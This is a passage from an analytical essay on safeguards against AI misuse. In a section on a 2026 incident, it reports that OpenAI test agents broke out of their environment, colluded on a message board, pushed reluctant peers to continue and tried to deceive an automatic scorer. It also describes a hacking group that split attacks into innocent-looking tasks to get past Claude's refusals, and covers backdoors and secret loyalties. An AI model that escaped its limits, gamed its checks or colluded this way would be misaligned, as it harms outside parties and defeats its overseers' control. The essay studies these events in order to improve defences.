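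The finished weights also need protection. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, lets a buyer confirm that they are installing the model that auditors tested. The check detects changes made to a copy on its way to the buyer, but not a secret loyalty that the developer's own staff planted before the audit.

If several people must approve every change to the data, the training code or the weights, an insider has to recruit or deceive colleagues. Software has to enforce this rule, since an xAI employee bypassed a review process for Grok's prompt that apparently relied on staff to follow it. The approvers must also be independent, because three engineers who all report to the person planning the coup may be little better than one. Davidson and his co-authors are especially concerned about the leaders of AI projects, so they recommend audits for secret loyalties and more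 government oversight. To be useful, outside auditors would need the training records and the weights, which companies guard closely for commercial reasons and because each extra person with access could steal them.

Davidson and his co-authors also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. One company's model could check another's work, or a fleet could run on several models so that a backdoor in one might disable only part of it. As with the satellites and radars that check each other's warnings, this works only if the models do not share a flaw. They might share one if the companies had started from the same open-weight model or collected the same poisoned web pages. A government would have to ask where each model came from and keep several suppliers available. When the Pentagon cut off Anthropic over its contract terms, it also lost one of the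 few models it could have used to check the others.

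## What the cases share, and which safeguards block the path

The director took access without permission in only two of the eight cases: the intrusions into power grids and company networks, and GoLaxy's fake accounts. In the other six, an owner granted the access or would have to grant it. Capability was rarely the main obstacle. Perimeter, for example, needed the least intelligence of any system in the table, even though its access was the most destructive.

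| Case | Director | Access | Capability needed | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Soviet, later Russian, leaders | Granted: codes and command rockets | Very low: a few if/then conditions | Held: leaders rejected an automatic mode. Uncertain: whether the crew could refuse |
| AI in US nuclear launches | The president | Not granted for launching; software already helps to analyse data | Low for reacting to a sensor, high for judging a warning | Held so far: codes, crews and keys. Missing: a binding law |
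| Claude and the Pentagon | The Pentagon | Granted: classified networks. Still needed for attacks: a link to targeting software | Reliable choice of targets | Failed: the supplier's contract terms. Partly held: the courts. Missing: a statute on autonomous weapons |
| Drug-design program | Its own researchers, as a test | Granted: the software. Absent: materials | Predicting toxicity | Missing: any limit on the program's objective. Untested: checks by chemical suppliers |
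| Industroyer and GTG-1002 | State hackers | Taken: by intrusion | Low for Industroyer, high for GTG-1002 | Failed: network barriers and Claude's refusals. Held: manual control in Kyiv. Late: account bans |
| Grok | xAI or its staff, and in July also users | Granted: an official account on the owner's platform | Ordinary fluent writing | Failed: review of changes. Late: xAI's own corrections |
| GoLaxy | The company, for state customers | Taken: fake accounts | Varied writing and consistent personas | Partly held: platforms' checks on accounts |
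| Backdoors | Whoever trains or poisons the model | Granted: by an owner unaware of the hidden instruction | Low for a fixed response, very high for a coup | Failed in experiments: safety training. Partly held: scanners and probes |

### Outsiders and owners

An outsider has to get past barriers that other people control. A terrorist still has to get DNA or chemicals from a supplier, a hacker has to reach a substation's controls, and an influence operator needs accounts. These barriers work even if the model complies with every request, so they also work against people who use an open-weight model or no AI at all.

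These safeguards are difficult to rely on because so many people have to maintain them. If each of 10,000 utilities had a 99 per cent chance of having closed the gaps that a particular model can exploit (the numbers are invented), about 100 would still be vulnerable. An attacker who wants a particular plant will probably fail, but one who doesn't care which utility they hit needs to find only one of those 100.

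An owner is already past these barriers, as xAI and the Soviet leadership were. An owner also employs most of the people who run the safeguards and can often rewrite the rules they follow. The remaining protection comes from divided authority, law, people who refuse to take part, and outside inspection.

Authority is divided when nobody can give the order alone. Activating Perimeter probably required three senior people. By contrast, an American president can order a launch alone, and one employee was apparently able to change Grok's instructions. The division has to exist before the bad order comes, because an owner who already intends harm has no reason to create it. The people who share the authority must also be independent of one another, because a minister the leader can dismiss on the spot adds little protection.

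The Anthropic dispute gives some idea of what law can do against a state. A judge suspended the government's measures four weeks after it announced them and struck them down after six months. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes the judge as writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. A month later, the appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the first ruling, which applied a different statute.

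Neither court decided whether an AI system may choose whom to attack, and without a statute on autonomous weapons they had little law to apply. Even four weeks, which is quick for a court, is far too slow to stop a missile launch or a drone attack already under way. Law works better on earlier steps, such as contracts, construction and testing, which take months or years.

A person's refusal stops a harmful order only if the plan needs that person. Two officers have to turn their keys together to launch a missile, so either can prevent their crew from launching by refusing. A soldier's refusal to join a coup matters less if the plotter has ten thousand robots. Each step an owner automates removes someone who could have refused, which is a drawback even when the software makes fewer mistakes than that person did.

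Outside inspection is weakest for nuclear weapons, where a failure would be worst. Nobody outside Russia can determine how much choice Perimeter's crew has, and neither the United States nor China can check that people still control the other's launches. AI companies sometimes let inspectors in but set many of the terms.

### Should governments restrict access or capability?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. It considers how one species has driven another to extinction, whether by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a system that killed everyone would cut off its own supplies unless the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, ran without human labour.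 A system could kill very large numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but people would first have to build the weapons and hand over control. Richards and colleagues call steps like these checkpoints, because people could stop at each one.

Their claim concerns extinction, and they are much less reassuring about smaller catastrophes. They accept that AI in a nuclear strike system could kill millions, and think a flawed, fairly unintelligent system is more likely to do so than a superintelligent one. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which, like Perimeter, operated according to fixed conditions.

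A checkpoint helps only if the person in charge of it wants to stop. An owner who intends the harm will go ahead, and frightened leaders may grant access because they think it makes them safer. Richards and colleagues also consider whether an AI system could manipulate people into deploying weapons for it. They recommend training and protective software, as used against phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords). This is sensible, but phishing still works on some people after decades of training.

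In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for concentrating on defences outside the model. They argue that whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model usually lacks. For example, a phishing attacker searches social media for targets, writes each one a persuasive email and then uses the passwords that come back. A model that writes only the email lacks the information to distinguish fraud from marketing. GTG-1002 exploited this weakness by giving copies of Claude small tasks that looked innocent. Giving the model more information about its users could improve its judgement, but someone could then steal that private data.

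Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where an attack arrives, with email filters, safer browsers, better-protected networks and checks on orders for dangerous biological material. They still want developers to train models to refuse, since this discourages casual attackers. Their argument is persuasive for attacks by outsiders, but their essay leaves out military AI, so it does not cover Perimeter, the launch rules or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They also assume that whoever runs these defences wants to use them, and on X the company that would have filtered Grok's posts also owned Grok.

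Other writers would restrict what models can do or who can get them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to one of them, Derek Thompson. By their account, Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and he seems to favour letting governments stop companies from releasing models that are too dangerous.

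The practical argument for restriction is that access is too widespread to police. A few companies train the most capable models, while every school, hospital, power company and small government office has to defend itself, and many lack the staff. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this but propose resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They admit that resilience requires work from far more organisations than restriction does, and that the American government is bad at coordinating such work. The outer barrier also has a large gap for some dangers. For example, a chemical supplier that checks orders against a list of known poisons can't catch a newly designed one.

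Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting AI would gain a few months at most. Nuclear arms control could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best commercial ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, ban open release and perhaps control what researchers publish. If it relied on these restrictions alone, a cheaper way to train models could suddenly make them ineffective, and the country would have few other defences ready.

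One objection to restrictions is that they take useful tools away from defenders. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Companies use them mainly for defence, because they can test their own software more thoroughly than an attacker can.

That comparison holds only partly, because the older programs find flaws but do not break into a network and decide what to do next, as an AI agent can. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it, and many utilities can't do that quickly. A delay of a few months is useful if people use it to make repairs, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

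Against outsiders, the two approaches can work together. Developers can briefly hold back the most dangerous capabilities while others strengthen the barriers that will remain when the restriction fails. If nobody can build an adequate barrier in time, as may be true for new chemical agents, there is more reason to keep the capability scarce for longer.

Restricting access to AI models could make things worse when the threat comes from their owners. It leaves the most capable models with a few companies and governments, which are the hardest to stop from misusing them, and gives the state more power over developers. Kapoor and Narayanan call the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic a "concerning" example of such control.

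### The Hugging Face intrusion

All these arguments about misuse depend on somebody wanting the harm. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to or given them access.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a practice program. Each agent had to work alone in a closed environment and use one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

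The agents rarely gave up on a task. They found a way to exchange messages, and then used previously unknown software flaws and exposed passwords to reach the internet and parts of Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

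Accounts of the attack's purpose differ. OpenAI says agents that looked for solutions online were a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to deceive it. Many had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the intrusion said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

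The agents clearly had the capability for the attack. They took the access themselves, starting from a software installation service that OpenAI had granted them and that could reach the internet. The case does not fit the third condition, direction, because people had given the agents a goal and a permitted method, and the attack was outside that method. The agents' reasoning shows that many of them recognised this and went ahead.

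The probability chain covers only directed harm. It starts with the chance that someone tells a system to do harm, so it would have put the chance of this intrusion at zero. To also cover harm that nobody ordered, its first condition would have to be that the system sets out to do something harmful, whether on a person's orders or as a means to another goal. Access, capability and the failure of safeguards would still matter as before.

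So an AI system can be dangerous without malicious programming. It can cause harm because someone hostile directs it, or because it pursues an ordinary goal by unacceptable means. The people who designed the agents' training did not intend the attack, but their choices made it more likely. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that such behaviour became more common during one training run behind the main model. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the intrusion, the company considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security.

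The agents also gave one another orders. While one agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The message had much the same effect as direction, which by definition comes from people. If a hostile person had been able to post on the board, they might have redirected hundreds of agents without changing their system prompts.

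Some agents declined to take part and described the attack as unethical in their reasoning. Their refusals did not stop the attack, because other agents could do the same work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. A refusal by one of many interchangeable agents is therefore much weaker protection than a refusal by a launch officer.

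Safeguards against hostile users, such as identity checks and account bans, would have been useless because there was no hostile user. Stronger barriers around the test and around Hugging Face could have worked whatever the agents' purpose. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument that defences against misuse would also protect against misaligned systems. The intrusion fits less well with their expectation that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions, because the agents reached another company's systems from a test, which is a less critical setting.

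Richards and colleagues could fairly answer that the agents reached servers, not weapons, and their argument that mass killing needs physical means still holds. But the intrusion weakens the assumption that people will notice when a system passes a checkpoint.

OpenAI's technical report predicts that attackers will deliberately copy and use this kind of collective, and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat to companies. A group with a hostile director would not have to discover by accident that its members could cooperate.

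Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from the six days that Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI. The company gave them over a thousand transcripts, but it chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. METR, where two of the three work, wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

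### When several safeguards fail together

If safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, their probabilities of failure multiply. For example, if three safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose there is also a 0.02 chance of some event that disables all three at once. The chance of total failure becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

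which is about 21 times as high. A fourth safeguard of the same quality, exposed to the same event, would lower the figure only to 0.0201. Halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to about 0.011. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones for real systems, but once there are a few layers it usually pays to look for whatever could defeat them together.

At OpenAI, a single decision about which safeguards to use in internal tests removed several layers of protection. The models ran without the instructions, classifiers and automatic reviewers that protect the public products, and without the monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that its public ChatGPT setup could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.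 That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened.

Shared causes also appear in the other cases. A single explosion in Moscow could meet two of Perimeter's conditions, and poisoned data could corrupt two models that check each other. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same software that one flaw exposed them all. When a system's owner directs the misuse, the shared cause is often a person. An official who can rewrite the policy on weapons, replace the supplier and appoint the reviewers may quickly remove three safeguards.

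Independent layers can also lose their advantage if an attacker keeps what they gain from each attempt. Suppose an attacker has a one in a hundred chance of passing each of three barriers on any try. If they have to pass all three in one attempt, they will need a million attempts on average. If they keep their place after each barrier, they will need only about 300, because the average numbers of attempts for each barrier are added instead of multiplied.

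OpenAI recommends several independent controls, reasoning that a group of agents would have to get round all of them at once. But its own agents could work in stages, because they posted discoveries and passwords on the message board and later agents continued from there. To make attackers face all the controls at once again, defenders have to notice an intrusion and take back what the attacker has gained, for instance by changing passwords and rebuilding machines. OpenAI did some of this in early July, and the rebuilding also erased the agents' messages. But it restarted the tests within days, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

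Staff had several chances to stop the activity. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June an alarm led responders to the test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service, but the leaders handling that incident did not realise how important the messages were. Each time, staff detected some of the activity, but those who received the warning either lacked full information or had no rule requiring them to stop it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

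OpenAI has since changed its default for the most severe alerts, so staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but staff who are unsure no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they pause the activity. The rule would do little against an owner who wanted the activity to continue, unless someone independent of that owner also received the alarm and could shut the system down.
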